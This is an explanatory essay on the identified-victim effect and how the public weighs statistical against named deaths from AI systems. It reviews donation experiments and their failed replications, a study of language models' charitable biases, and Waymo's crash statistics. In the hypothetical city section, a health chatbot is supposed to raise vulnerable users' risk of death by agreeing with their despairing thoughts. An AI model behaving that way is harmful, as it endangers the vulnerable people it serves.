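# Identified victims and statistical lives in public judgments of AI risk

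## Identified lives and statistical lives

The identified-victim effect is people's tendency to help or care about an identified person more than unidentified people in equal need. Economists have discussed it since 1968 and psychologists have tested it since the 1990s, mostly with examples from charity, medicine and public safety. It matters for AI because a widely used system can reduce total deaths and still kill particular people, whose names the public often learns.

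In 2018 a prototype Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), her death led the US road-safety regulator to open its first investigation into a pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle and effectively ended Uber's self-driving program.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. According to the company, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance than average human drivers would have had in the same places, or 55 fewer crashes. Writing about an earlier batch of the same data, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars were preventing one such crash every eight days, and added, "These percentages describe a rate, but what they add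 up to is people." Nobody can name those people, because a pedestrian who got home safely in Phoenix last spring has no way of knowing whether a human driver would have hit her.

### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast between identified and statistical lives in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own." *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the essay's best-known passage. In it, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with coins to save her. But when people read in a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly, Schelling wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

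*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) recounts that Schelling, writing about public investment, thought the worth of a human life too "awesome" a subject for economists. He instead posed a question they could answer, which was how much it is worth to the people who may die to make death slightly less probable. Governments now use much the same reasoning to put a money value on statistical lives.

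The girl is an identified person, someone whom a name or situation already singles out as the one who suffers, or will suffer, the harm. A miner trapped behind a rockfall is an identified person even before anyone above ground knows which miner it is. A statistical life is one expected death spread as small risks over many people, so that nobody can say who will die.

Expected deaths are the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of dying. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* gives the simplest case, in which 10,000 people each have their risk of dying from pollution reduced by 1 in 10,000, saving one statistical life. Banzhaf describes a city of a million people where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk by only 1 in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points, yet the city can expect two fewer deaths. When groups face different risks,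 the total is the sum of each group's expected deaths. These figures are averages, so the cleaner air might save nobody, or five people.

People can judge a risk ex ante, by the chances each person faces before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what finally happens to each person. Ex ante, Herzberg was one of many people in Tempe with a tiny chance of being killed by a test car, whereas an ex post judgment considers her as the person who died.

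A crash victim becomes an identified person at the moment of the crash, but the person whom a safer car spares usually never does. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, offers two possible explanations. There may be a fact about who would have died that our instruments can't detect, or there may be no such fact because the answer depends on chance events that never took place. He thinks it reasonable to see mass vaccination in the second way, so that once the population has had the vaccine, nothing settles who exactly would have died without it. Traffic seems similar, because whether a human driver would have hit a particular pedestrian depends on a trip that never happened.

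### Five differences that usually come together

Schelling's girl and his hospital patients differ in nearly every way that could affect a donor. Jenni and Loewenstein listed four such differences, and later researchers made finer distinctions. Five distinctions matter for deaths linked to AI.

Whether a victim has already been determined is a different question from whether anyone knows who the victim is. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) isolated the first factor by asking people to give money toward a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family from a short list, and others read that it was about to choose from the same list. Neither group learned which family it was. Only the timing of the choice differed, so sympathy for a particular face or story could not explain any difference in giving.

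Another consideration is how much people know about the victim. News coverage supplies photographs, weeping parents and live pictures of the rescue, and Schelling wrote that "the more we know, the more we care." Jenni and Loewenstein regard this as a natural reaction but a poor basis for policy, since a government that gave priority to more familiar victims would be helping people according to how much media coverage they received.

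People also tend to respond more strongly to one victim than to a group, which psychologists call the singularity effect. This is easy to confuse with the effect of identification, because the usual comparison is between one named child and many anonymous ones. But a group can consist entirely of identified people, such as the 120 passengers named on a missing airliner's passenger list.

The same airliner illustrates the concentration of risk. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that if 120 people will die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but after the crash they are 120 out of 120. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* gives the example of a miner trapped by a collapse, who will certainly die without an expensive rescue. The same money would buy safety measures that cut the risk of death by almost one percentage point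 for each of 100 other miners. Either option saves about one life in expectation, but the rescue concentrates the benefit on one miner, while the safety measures spread it across 100.

Jenni and Loewenstein are wary of giving moral weight to how concentrated deaths are within a group, because concentration depends on how the group is defined. Suppose only a tenth of a population is susceptible to one disease, which kills all of them, while everyone in the same population is susceptible to another, which kills a tenth of them. Both diseases kill the same number of people, and Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it makes sense to treat them differently. They allow that it is more reasonable to treat some sets of people as groups than others. For example, a disease that kills a whole family may reasonably upset people more than one that kills the same number of strangers around the country.

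Finally, the harm may or may not still be preventable. Schelling's girl was alive and the operation could help her. Herzberg was dead by the time the public heard of her, and all that anyone could do was blame, compensate, or change the rules for future pedestrians, who are themselves statistical lives. Most of the classic examples concern rescue, so they don't carry over to such a death without further argument. Still, feeling for a victim can outlast the emergency. In 1987 eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and Jenni and Loewenstein report that her family received over $700,000 in the months after she came out. (Small and Loewenstein describe the same money as sent for the rescue effort, which would make it a much less curious fact.)

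These five differences are hard to study one at a time, partly because some are logically linked. A victim who is certain to die without help makes up 100% of the group at risk, so certainty implies concentration. The reverse doesn't hold, because everyone in a town may be susceptible to a disease that rarely kills. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that no experiment could combine their four factors in every possible way, though an experiment could vary one factor while holding the rest fixed.

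Even philosophers' simplified examples tend to vary both whether a person is identified and how much risk she faces. In one of Żuradzki's, five women are in danger, and without help Alice and one of the other four will die. A rescuer can save either Alice or whichever of the four would otherwise have died, but not both. One woman dies either way, and the rescuer knows nothing personal about any of them. Yet Alice faces certain death, while each of the others, as far as the rescuer can tell, faces a 1 in 4 chance of it. Someone who prefers to save Alice might be responding to the fact that she is already identified or to her higher risk. Some definitions also combine the two factors. Stefánsson uses one, taken from Cohen and colleagues, on which the favored people are those "identified as those at high risk of great harm."

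A finding that photographs raise donations would not show whether people respond to determination alone, or how they react to a death that a company has caused. Żuradzki distinguishes readiness to help identified people from reluctance to harm them, and notes that experimenters have documented the reluctance less well. Deaths linked to AI mostly involve harm. He also knew of no experiment that distinguished beneficiaries we merely can't identify from those for whom there is no fact about who they are, the distinction that matters for the people robotaxis spare.

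### A city of a million

In a hypothetical city of a million people, all equally exposed to traffic, human drivers kill 10 residents in an average year, so each resident's annual risk is 10 in a million. If robotaxis replaced the human drivers, they would kill 2 residents a year, and each resident's risk would fall to 2 in a million. Everyone's risk would drop by the same small amount, 8 in a million, and there would be 8 fewer deaths in an average year.

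The 2 would probably not have been among the 10, because software fails in different places and at different times than a drunk or tired human does. If the two kinds of crash strike residents independently, the chance that even one of the 2 would have been among the 10 is about 1 in 50,000. Judged ex post, then, the switch spares about 10 people and kills 2 others who would almost certainly have lived under the old system. The city will only ever learn the names of the 2 who were killed.

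The city is also unlikely to avoid the problem by luck. If robotaxi deaths are independent and average 2 a year, the chance of at least one is about 86% in any one year and over 99.99% across five years. The officials who license the cars know that they will probably soon face a bereaved family, but they don't know which one.

Now suppose the new technology is a chatbot that residents consult about their health and their troubles. Without it, 10 residents a year die from causes that good advice could prevent, and everyone's risk is again 1 in 100,000. The chatbot helps 990,000 residents, whose risk falls to 1 in 990,000. The remaining 10,000 are vulnerable in some way that makes its replies dangerous, perhaps because it agrees with despairing thoughts that a friend would have challenged. Their risk rises to 1 in 10,000.

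| Situation | People | Annual risk for each | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Robotaxis | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |
| No chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Chatbot, most users | 990,000 | 1 in 990,000 | 1 |
| Chatbot, vulnerable users | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The chatbot and the robotaxis each cut expected deaths from 10 to 2. But the robotaxis lower every resident's risk, while the chatbot makes the risk ten times worse for one resident in a hundred.

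If nobody can tell who the vulnerable users are, each resident has a 1% chance of being one of them and, on that evidence, an overall risk of 1 in 500,000, the same as with the robotaxis. Once a questionnaire or a chat history identifies the 10,000 vulnerable users, the chatbot's risks plainly outweigh its benefits for them. It is unclear whether this changes anything for those people or only for the observer. Stefánsson raises this difficulty with the example of Daphne, whose estimated chance of survival goes up when new evidence comes in. She would welcome the news, but it would not make the world better for her, only show that it was already better for her than anyone had thought.

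Suppose the city switches to robotaxis, one of them kills a named child in the first spring, and the residents vote to bring back the human drivers, which is expected to cause 8 more deaths a year. We can ask what caused the vote (the child's photograph, the fact that there was one victim and not several, anger at the company, or something else) and whether the residents were justified. Scholars disagree about whether the preference for identified people is justified, even in the older cases. Jenni and Loewenstein cite some who condemn it as irrational and others who praise it as humane. According to a passage reproduced on Econlib, Schelling did not consider it economically irrational for a community to spend millions on a trapped miner and refuse $200,000 for a guardrail that would save a life a year, because abandoning a known victim in distress is different from running a small risk on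 the road.

Scholars disagree about how far the two questions depend on each other. Jenni and Loewenstein hold that whether the effect can be defended depends partly on what causes it. Stefánsson defends giving priority to identified people while granting that many who do so may be reasoning badly about statistics. On his view, the residents could have a good reason for their vote even if that reason did not influence them.

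## Does naming a victim make people give more?

Psychologists have studied the identified-victim effect mainly by paying people a few dollars and then asking them to give some of it to charity. In the best-known early experiments, people gave about twice as much to a named child as to a famine described in figures. Larger tests since then have found almost no difference. So when a city votes out its robotaxis after one kills a child, the child's name and photograph are a weaker explanation for the vote than they would have seemed twenty years ago.

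### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments feature Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to complete a survey about technology products. Each person then got an envelope and a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. The other had Rokia's photograph and a description of her poverty and hunger, with a promise that any donation would go to her. People sealed their donations in private, and the charity received the money.

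The first experiment had 121 participants. Those who read only the letter gave an average of $2.83 after Rokia's story and $1.17 after the statistics. The rest first read a short lesson about the effect, which contrasted the donations for Jessica McClure with the weak public reaction to the thousands of children who would die in car crashes in the coming year. After the lesson, people gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson narrowed the gap mainly because people gave less to Rokia.

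Small and colleagues worried that the lesson's wording had swayed people. It said that people react "more strongly" to individuals, which readers might take to mean too strongly. In a second experiment, with 99 people, half read instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The change made no detectable difference.

A third experiment, with 159 people, included a letter that combined Rokia's story with the statistics. People who read it gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for those who read only Rokia's story and $1.14 for those who read only the statistics. In the fourth experiment, 165 people first completed a short questionnaire in which they either solved arithmetic problems or wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby." Those who did arithmetic gave much less to Rokia than those who wrote about their feelings, but gifts to the statistical victims differed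 little between the two groups.

| Before reading the letter | Average gift after statistics | Average gift after Rokia's story |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first experiment) | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect (first experiment) | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| Nothing (third experiment) | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| Arithmetic (fourth experiment) | $1.54 | $1.19 |
| Questions about feelings (fourth experiment) | $1.45 | $2.34 |

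Small and colleagues attribute the pattern to sympathy, which Rokia's story arouses at once and careful thought weakens. Statistics arouse too little sympathy for thought to weaken, and thinking harder doesn't produce more. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," they wrote. They doubted that correcting the effect would benefit charities or the public, because the money people withheld from Rokia did not go to anyone else in need.

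Only the fourth experiment manipulated feeling directly, and everyone in it answered a questionnaire before reading the letter. The arithmetic may therefore have lowered gifts to Rokia, or the questions about feelings may have raised them, or both. The first experiment's result is more awkward. Participants who had read about Rokia and those who had read the statistics did not differ significantly in how upset, sympathetic and touched they said they were. Feelings did predict gifts best among people who saw Rokia's story without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), which Small and colleagues call suggestive.

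The result is also hard to interpret, and no extra question could fix that. Rokia and the famine's victims differ in as many ways as Schelling's girl and his hospital patients do. Five dollars might also make a visible difference to her, while its effect in Ethiopia would be negligible. The gap in gifts shows that one or more of these differences mattered to these participants, but not which.

### Taking the bundle apart

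In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate the possible causes. Their participants rated importance and gave no money. In the first study, 127 students and shoppers read pairs of short scenarios that were meant to differ in only one respect. Most rated each scenario separately, among other questions. The other 41 compared the two scenarios side by side, which showed whether people would keep a preference once they could see the difference it was based on.

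Describing victims more vividly did not reliably make people care more about them. One pair of scenarios described a driver who needed a helicopter rescue, either as "a person" or as a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the people who rated both, 64 gave them equal importance, 13 put the anonymous driver first and 8 put the secretary first. In a second study, 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport read a news story about someone trapped in a collapsed parking garage. Some versions included the victim's age, job and family, and some added a photograph. The extra detail had no consistent effect on support for closing a nearby freeway to protect the victim. People who saw the photograph said they cared slightly less, though the difference could easily have been chance.

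The airport study did reproduce the overall effect when it varied all the factors at once. People imagined being a hospital administrator who had refused to pay for one of two things, each with a 0.1% chance of saving a child: an experimental treatment for a child already dying of lead poisoning, or a screening program for the whole community. They felt more responsible for a child's death when they had refused the treatment than when they had refused the screening.

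The explanation with the most support was proportion, meaning the share of the people at risk who would be saved. One program would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year, and another would save all 25 who die at a particular highway interchange. Of the 86 people who rated the programs separately, 44 gave the interchange program more importance and 13 gave it less. Another 41 people compared the programs side by side and could see that both would save 25 lives, yet 21 preferred the interchange program and only 3 preferred the national one. In the airport study, people gave higher priority to a project that would save two pedestrians a year when the two were half of the four deaths at that intersection than when they were two of Pennsylvania's 1,700, although this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

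Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name for the phenomenon, since saving an identified victim saves her whole reference group. They also saw a weakness in their test. People could reasonably prefer a program that ends all deaths at one place to one that slightly reduces a national total, because the first may sound more effective, more believable or better value.

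Jenni and Loewenstein also tested the effect of certainty, using a hypothetical batch of yogurt. In one version, 10 contaminated containers would definitely kill whoever ate them. In the other, 1,000 customers each had a 1% chance of a fatal allergy. People who rated the cases separately cared more about the certain deaths, by 26 to 6, but the preference almost disappeared when others compared the cases directly. Jenni and Loewenstein noticed afterward that a company is easier to blame for contamination than for a customer's allergy. A similar difference in blame would affect almost any comparison between a death that an AI product caused and one that it failed to prevent.

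Small and Loewenstein's charity-house experiment, which isolated the effect of the recipient having already been chosen, followed an earlier one with students at Carnegie Mellon. Each student received $10 in tokens, and half then drew a card that took the money away. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, identified only by a number drawn from a bag. Some drew the number just before deciding how much to share, and others just after. In a sample of 76, the average gift was $3.42 from those who drew first and $2.12 from those who drew afterward. Of those who drew first, 46% gave away at least half, compared with 19% of those who drew afterward.

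In the charity experiment, 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport and in shopping centers each earned $5 for a survey. They then gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already selected the family and $2.33 when it had not. The list of candidates was the same in both cases, so neither vividness nor proportion can explain the gap.

The evidence from these experiments is thin. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the charity experiment about one time in 20. In the laboratory experiment, Small and Loewenstein assigned people to conditions in whole groups of ten, so the 76 participants provide somewhat less information than they would have if assigned individually. The researchers suspected that a person who has already been selected is easier to imagine and to feel for. But when they showed the two charity letters to another 42 students, both letters produced similar sympathy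 and feelings of responsibility. They pointed out that students who aren't being asked for money may not feel much in response to either letter.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identification increases giving to a group as well as to an individual. Participants at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight, with or without identifying details that included a picture. A single identified child attracted considerably more money than a single unidentified one, but identification had little effect for the group of eight. Majumder and colleagues (2024), who later repeated the second of the three experiments, describe it in more detail in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*. The children would die without an expensive new drug, and the students said how much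 they were willing to contribute, without having to pay it. Each of the four groups had only about 30 students. Neither the number of children nor identification made a difference overall, but the effect of identification depended on the number of children. The third experiment, with real money, had a similar outcome.

The explanation again involves feeling, but specifically distress, which means being worried and upset oneself, as distinct from feeling sympathy for the child. A single person forms a coherent unit in the mind in a way that eight people do not, so a lone identified child causes more distress. In a second paper from the same year, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov collected real contributions and also let some people consider the single child and the group together. According to Small and colleagues, those people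 gave similar amounts to each, and fewer of them gave anything. Kogut and Ritov concluded from ratings of emotion in a further experiment that the extra money came from stronger feelings toward a single identified victim, not toward identified victims in general.

Other psychologists have gone further, proposing that people grow numb as the number of victims rises. Slovic proposes that feeling is strongest for one victim, begins to fade at two and collapses for large numbers. In a 2014 experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues compared responses to one, two and eight children in need. As the number rose, participants reported less positive feeling about giving, and the muscle that produces a smile became less active.

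Numbing is hard to distinguish from a preference for saving a larger proportion of the people at risk. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes the classic case, a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The thought of 250,000 people in danger might have dulled their feelings, or they might simply have noticed that 4,500 is 41% of the smaller total and less than 2% of the larger one. Comparing one child with eight is a better test of numbing, at least if the donor's money would save every child in both cases.

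### Repeating the experiments

In 2016 Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 41 comparisons from 13 articles. They found an average effect of r = 0.05, a correlation where 0 would mean that identification made no difference. For effects this small, r is about half of d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers), so the average d is about 0.10. Gifts in the Rokia experiments had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an effect of this size would be about 20 cents out of $5, compared with the $1.66 gap in the first Rokia experiment.

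The average r was 0.10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for identified groups, which fits Kogut and Ritov's finding. Studies with photographs showed a small effect and studies without them almost none, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 41 comparisons also include a few in which researchers were trying to remove the effect, such as the donations made after Small and colleagues' lesson. These lower the overall average, so 0.05 may understate the effect in ordinary appeals.

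Publication bias has the opposite effect. Journals are more likely to print positive results than null ones, and small studies produce more variable results than large ones, so the small studies that get published tend to be those that happened to find a big effect. Lee and Feeley checked for this by plotting each result against its precision, and saw no serious asymmetry. Yet according to Majumder and colleagues, the three studies with the most statistical power all found effects of almost zero, including one with 12,802 participants and an r of 0.004.

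Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the same collection in 2023, using a method that averages over many statistical models, some with publication bias and some without. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and found the data about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. Their average r was 0.002, which would amount to less than a cent in the Rokia experiments. This number is better read as strong evidence against an effect across the whole collection than as a precise measurement of a tiny one, because the average gives most of its weight to models in which the effect is exactly zero. Some particular kind of appeal could still work.

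The same three researchers repeated the Rokia experiment, this time with hypothetical donations. In the first experiment of the original study, identifying the victim explained about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication, the estimate was zero, and the plausible range went no higher than 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the Rokia study and records it as failed.

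Majumder and colleagues then repeated the comparison of one child with eight. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. The sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give to save one sick child or eight. Their answers did not detectably depend on the number of children, on whether the children had names and faces, or on whether a single child had them. Distress and sympathy showed no detectable differences either, although people who felt more distress were willing to give more, as in the older work.

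### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

Studies that use hypothetical donations may miss the effect, because people who pay nothing may be equally generous to everyone. The original Rokia experiments used real cash. Lee and Feeley's figures lend this objection some support, since the average effect in studies with actual donations (r = 0.08) was statistically significant. The objection has less force against Majumder and colleagues, because the experiment they repeated had also used hypothetical gifts. A 2022 study by Moche and colleagues, described in a signed peer review by Feldman, is also some evidence against it. A sample of Swedes said they were willing to give more to a single victim but did not do so when the donations were real.

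Majumder and colleagues raise several other doubts about their own test. The students in the original study could name any amount, while the new participants had to choose between $0 and $5. Many chose $5, which limited how much donations could differ between conditions. The new test used Kogut and Ritov's photographs, slightly distorted to protect the children's identity, and gave the children American names instead of Israeli ones. Its participants were also older and more varied than a class of undergraduates in Jerusalem.

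The $5 limit seems to me the most serious of these in principle, but one result suggests that the scale could register a real preference. Participants who read that the children were Russian were willing to give less than those who read that the children were American (d = 0.24). A scale that detected this difference should also have detected an effect of the size that Kogut and Ritov reported.

Feldman co-wrote the Rokia replication, the one-or-eight replication and Ziano and colleagues' work on numbing, so a habit of one research group could have affected all three. But other groups have had similar trouble. Feldman's list includes three studies by Moche and Västfjäll in 2021, with 1,508 people from different countries, in which identification had no overall effect on any measure. Västfjäll had led the 2014 experiment on fading compassion, so he was unlikely to be looking for reasons to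 doubt this line of research.

Real money, a face-to-face request and a touching photograph might still together produce an effect that an online survey can't. The early experiments mostly had these features, but they were also small, and publication bias is worst among small experiments. A large test with real donations and the original Rokia letter would help settle the question.

### What is left of the five differences

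The concentration of risk is the best supported of the five differences between Schelling's girl and his hospital patients. In both of Jenni and Loewenstein's studies, people preferred to save a large share of a small group rather than a small share of a large one, even when they could see that the number of lives was the same. However, the studies measured ratings, not donations, and Majumder and colleagues cite Ziano and colleagues' replication as a reason for caution about the related result on 4,500 lives. If the preference is real, a robotaxi company should win more support by saying it has cut serious crashes by 95% than by saying it has prevented 55 of them.

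The singularity effect is in dispute. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, supports the view that help declines as the group of victims grows. The largest direct test of Kogut and Ritov's design found no decline. But Majumder and colleagues observe that their participants still behaved oddly, because they offered the same amount for eight dying children as for one, though eight need more help. This result weakens the claim that people care less about eight victims than about one, but not the claim that they fail to care more about eight. The second claim probably matters more for AI risk, because it would mean that a system that prevents 800 deaths gets little more credit than one that prevents 100.

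The evidence that people give more once the victim has been chosen comes from Small and Loewenstein's two experiments. Later work has hardly tested this, since Lee and Feeley left those experiments out of their meta-analysis and neither replication varied when the victim was chosen. The evidence is weaker for the idea that people give more when they know more about the victim. Jenni and Loewenstein found no effect from adding personal details, and names and photographs made no difference in the large replications.

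Donation experiments barely address whether the harm can still be prevented, because everyone in them can still be helped. Jenni and Loewenstein came closest when they compared someone already poisoned by a pesticide, but whom doctors could still save, with someone about to be exposed to it. People who rated the cases separately leaned toward prevention, by 24 to 12, perhaps because it would have been so easy not to spray.

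A death that has already happened can make people angry in a way that a famine appeal does not. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people punished an identified wrongdoer more severely than a statistical one, apparently because they were angrier. The replications of the charity experiments do not affect this result. It is unclear whether the result applies when the wrongdoer is a company rather than a person, but after a fatal crash people can usually identify both a victim and someone to blame, and having someone to blame could matter more than having an identified victim.

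Attention may matter more than either, in which case the bias lies largely in which deaths become news. Every participant in these experiments was asked to read a letter. Outside the laboratory, millions of people who would never open a report on preventive care will follow the story of a child in a well. Even if the readers of each gave the same amount per person, the child would receive far more. The donations to Jessica McClure's family are therefore compatible with naming a victim having no effect on the individual reader, and so is a public outcry over one named victim of a self-driving car.

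### Language models with five dollars to give

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up the identified-victim effect even if it is weak or absent in people. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models from nine companies in March and April 2026, collecting 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. The basic test was the Rokia experiment with a hypothetical $5. On average, the models gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, an effect size of d = 0.223.

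The models varied widely around this average. Eight clearly gave more to the identified victim, with the largest effect in Kimi K2.5 (d = 1.56). GPT-5.2 (d = −0.85) and DeepSeek-R1 (d = −0.43) clearly gave more to the statistical victims. Two others gave the full $5 every time. Raiyan suspects that training models to be helpful strengthens the effect, because the version of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B trained to follow instructions had a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the version without that training. This can't be confirmed with the smaller LLaMA models, because one always gave the maximum and the other often gave unusable answers.

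Raiyan then added an instruction to reason step by step about the situation, the impact of a donation and the effective use of charitable money. The effect size (d) rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Average gifts to the identified victim rose from $3.00 to $3.26, while gifts to the statistical victims stayed at about $2.83. An instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar removed the effect. Raiyan suggests that the increase occurred because each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next more likely to be sympathetic, but he has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. Reasoning can't strengthen the effect in general, because DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, tended to favor the statistical victims.

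The models resembled people only in some ways. They gave less to the identified victim after doing arithmetic, as people did in the fourth Rokia experiment. The lesson about the effect left their gifts to the identified victim unchanged and reduced gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents. This widened the gap, whereas the lesson had closed it among Small and colleagues' participants. The result is nearer to the reverse of the human one, although Raiyan calls it a close replication. The models also showed no singularity effect. With full personal details, one child and a group of eight both received $3.59 or $3.60. In a separate experiment, the models did show something like numbing, as gifts fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million.

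Raiyan describes the models' overall effect as about twice the human one, taking Lee and Feeley's figure for a single identified victim to be d = 0.10. This seems to confuse d with r. Lee and Feeley's figure was r = 0.10, which is a d of about 0.20, so the models' effect is roughly equal to the human one. It is about twice the human effect only when compared with Lee and Feeley's overall average. The reanalysis by Maier and colleagues puts the human d at about 0.004, and by that estimate the models have a modest bias that people on average may not have.

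One possible reason is that the models are reproducing the published result of the Rokia experiment, which may appear many times in their training data. When Raiyan asked about the effect directly, 94.5% of the answers described it correctly. His prompts also reused Rokia's name, the $5 and Save the Children, and in nine of the ten experiments he told the model to answer as a participant in a behavioral economics study.

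## Self-driving cars: safety statistics and single crashes

Waymo says it avoided 55 crashes involving serious injury or death in 271.3 million driverless miles. Its published crash rates imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes and that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a difference of 55. The count for Waymo's cars comes from crash reports that anyone can download, while the figure for human drivers is an estimate.

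### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars, and Waymo uses those reports to count its own crashes. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a crash rate well below the benchmark in San Francisco could be average in Phoenix.

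When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with one crash in 200 miles.

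Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers. Waymo corrects for this in its benchmark for injuries of any severity, but not in its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of the missing crashes. The uncorrected benchmarks probably make human drivers look a little safer than they are.

The comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says that fault is a legal question, and the human totals include blameless drivers too, so counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would bias the comparison in its favor. Counting all crashes also captures driving that is dangerous but legal, such as braking so abruptly that other people run into the car.

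However, the count includes crashes that Waymo could hardly have prevented. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026, presumably two of the three counted. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes both. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him.

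Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published the peer-reviewed version of this method, covering 56.7 million miles. Its main addition was to divide the crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo's later data, from almost five times the distance, show much the same pattern:

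| Crashes with any reported injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 72 | 2 |
| Crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, where the Waymo is usually the car in front and can do least to prevent them. This pattern makes the overall reduction more believable, since a quirk of reporting would be unlikely to produce it.

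Waymo employees did most of this work, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has now done an outside study. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read several companies' reports of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The researchers still had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish it.

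Robotaxi injury statistics look better partly because the cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of driverless and human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the robotaxi was carrying someone. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, though, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, who are never inside the car, fell by 93%.

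### Why deaths are harder to compare

Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported a calculation that Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million, which made it look worse than human drivers. *The Argument* replied that this compares deaths per mile for human drivers with vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile for Waymo. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, and *The Argument* estimated that a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles.

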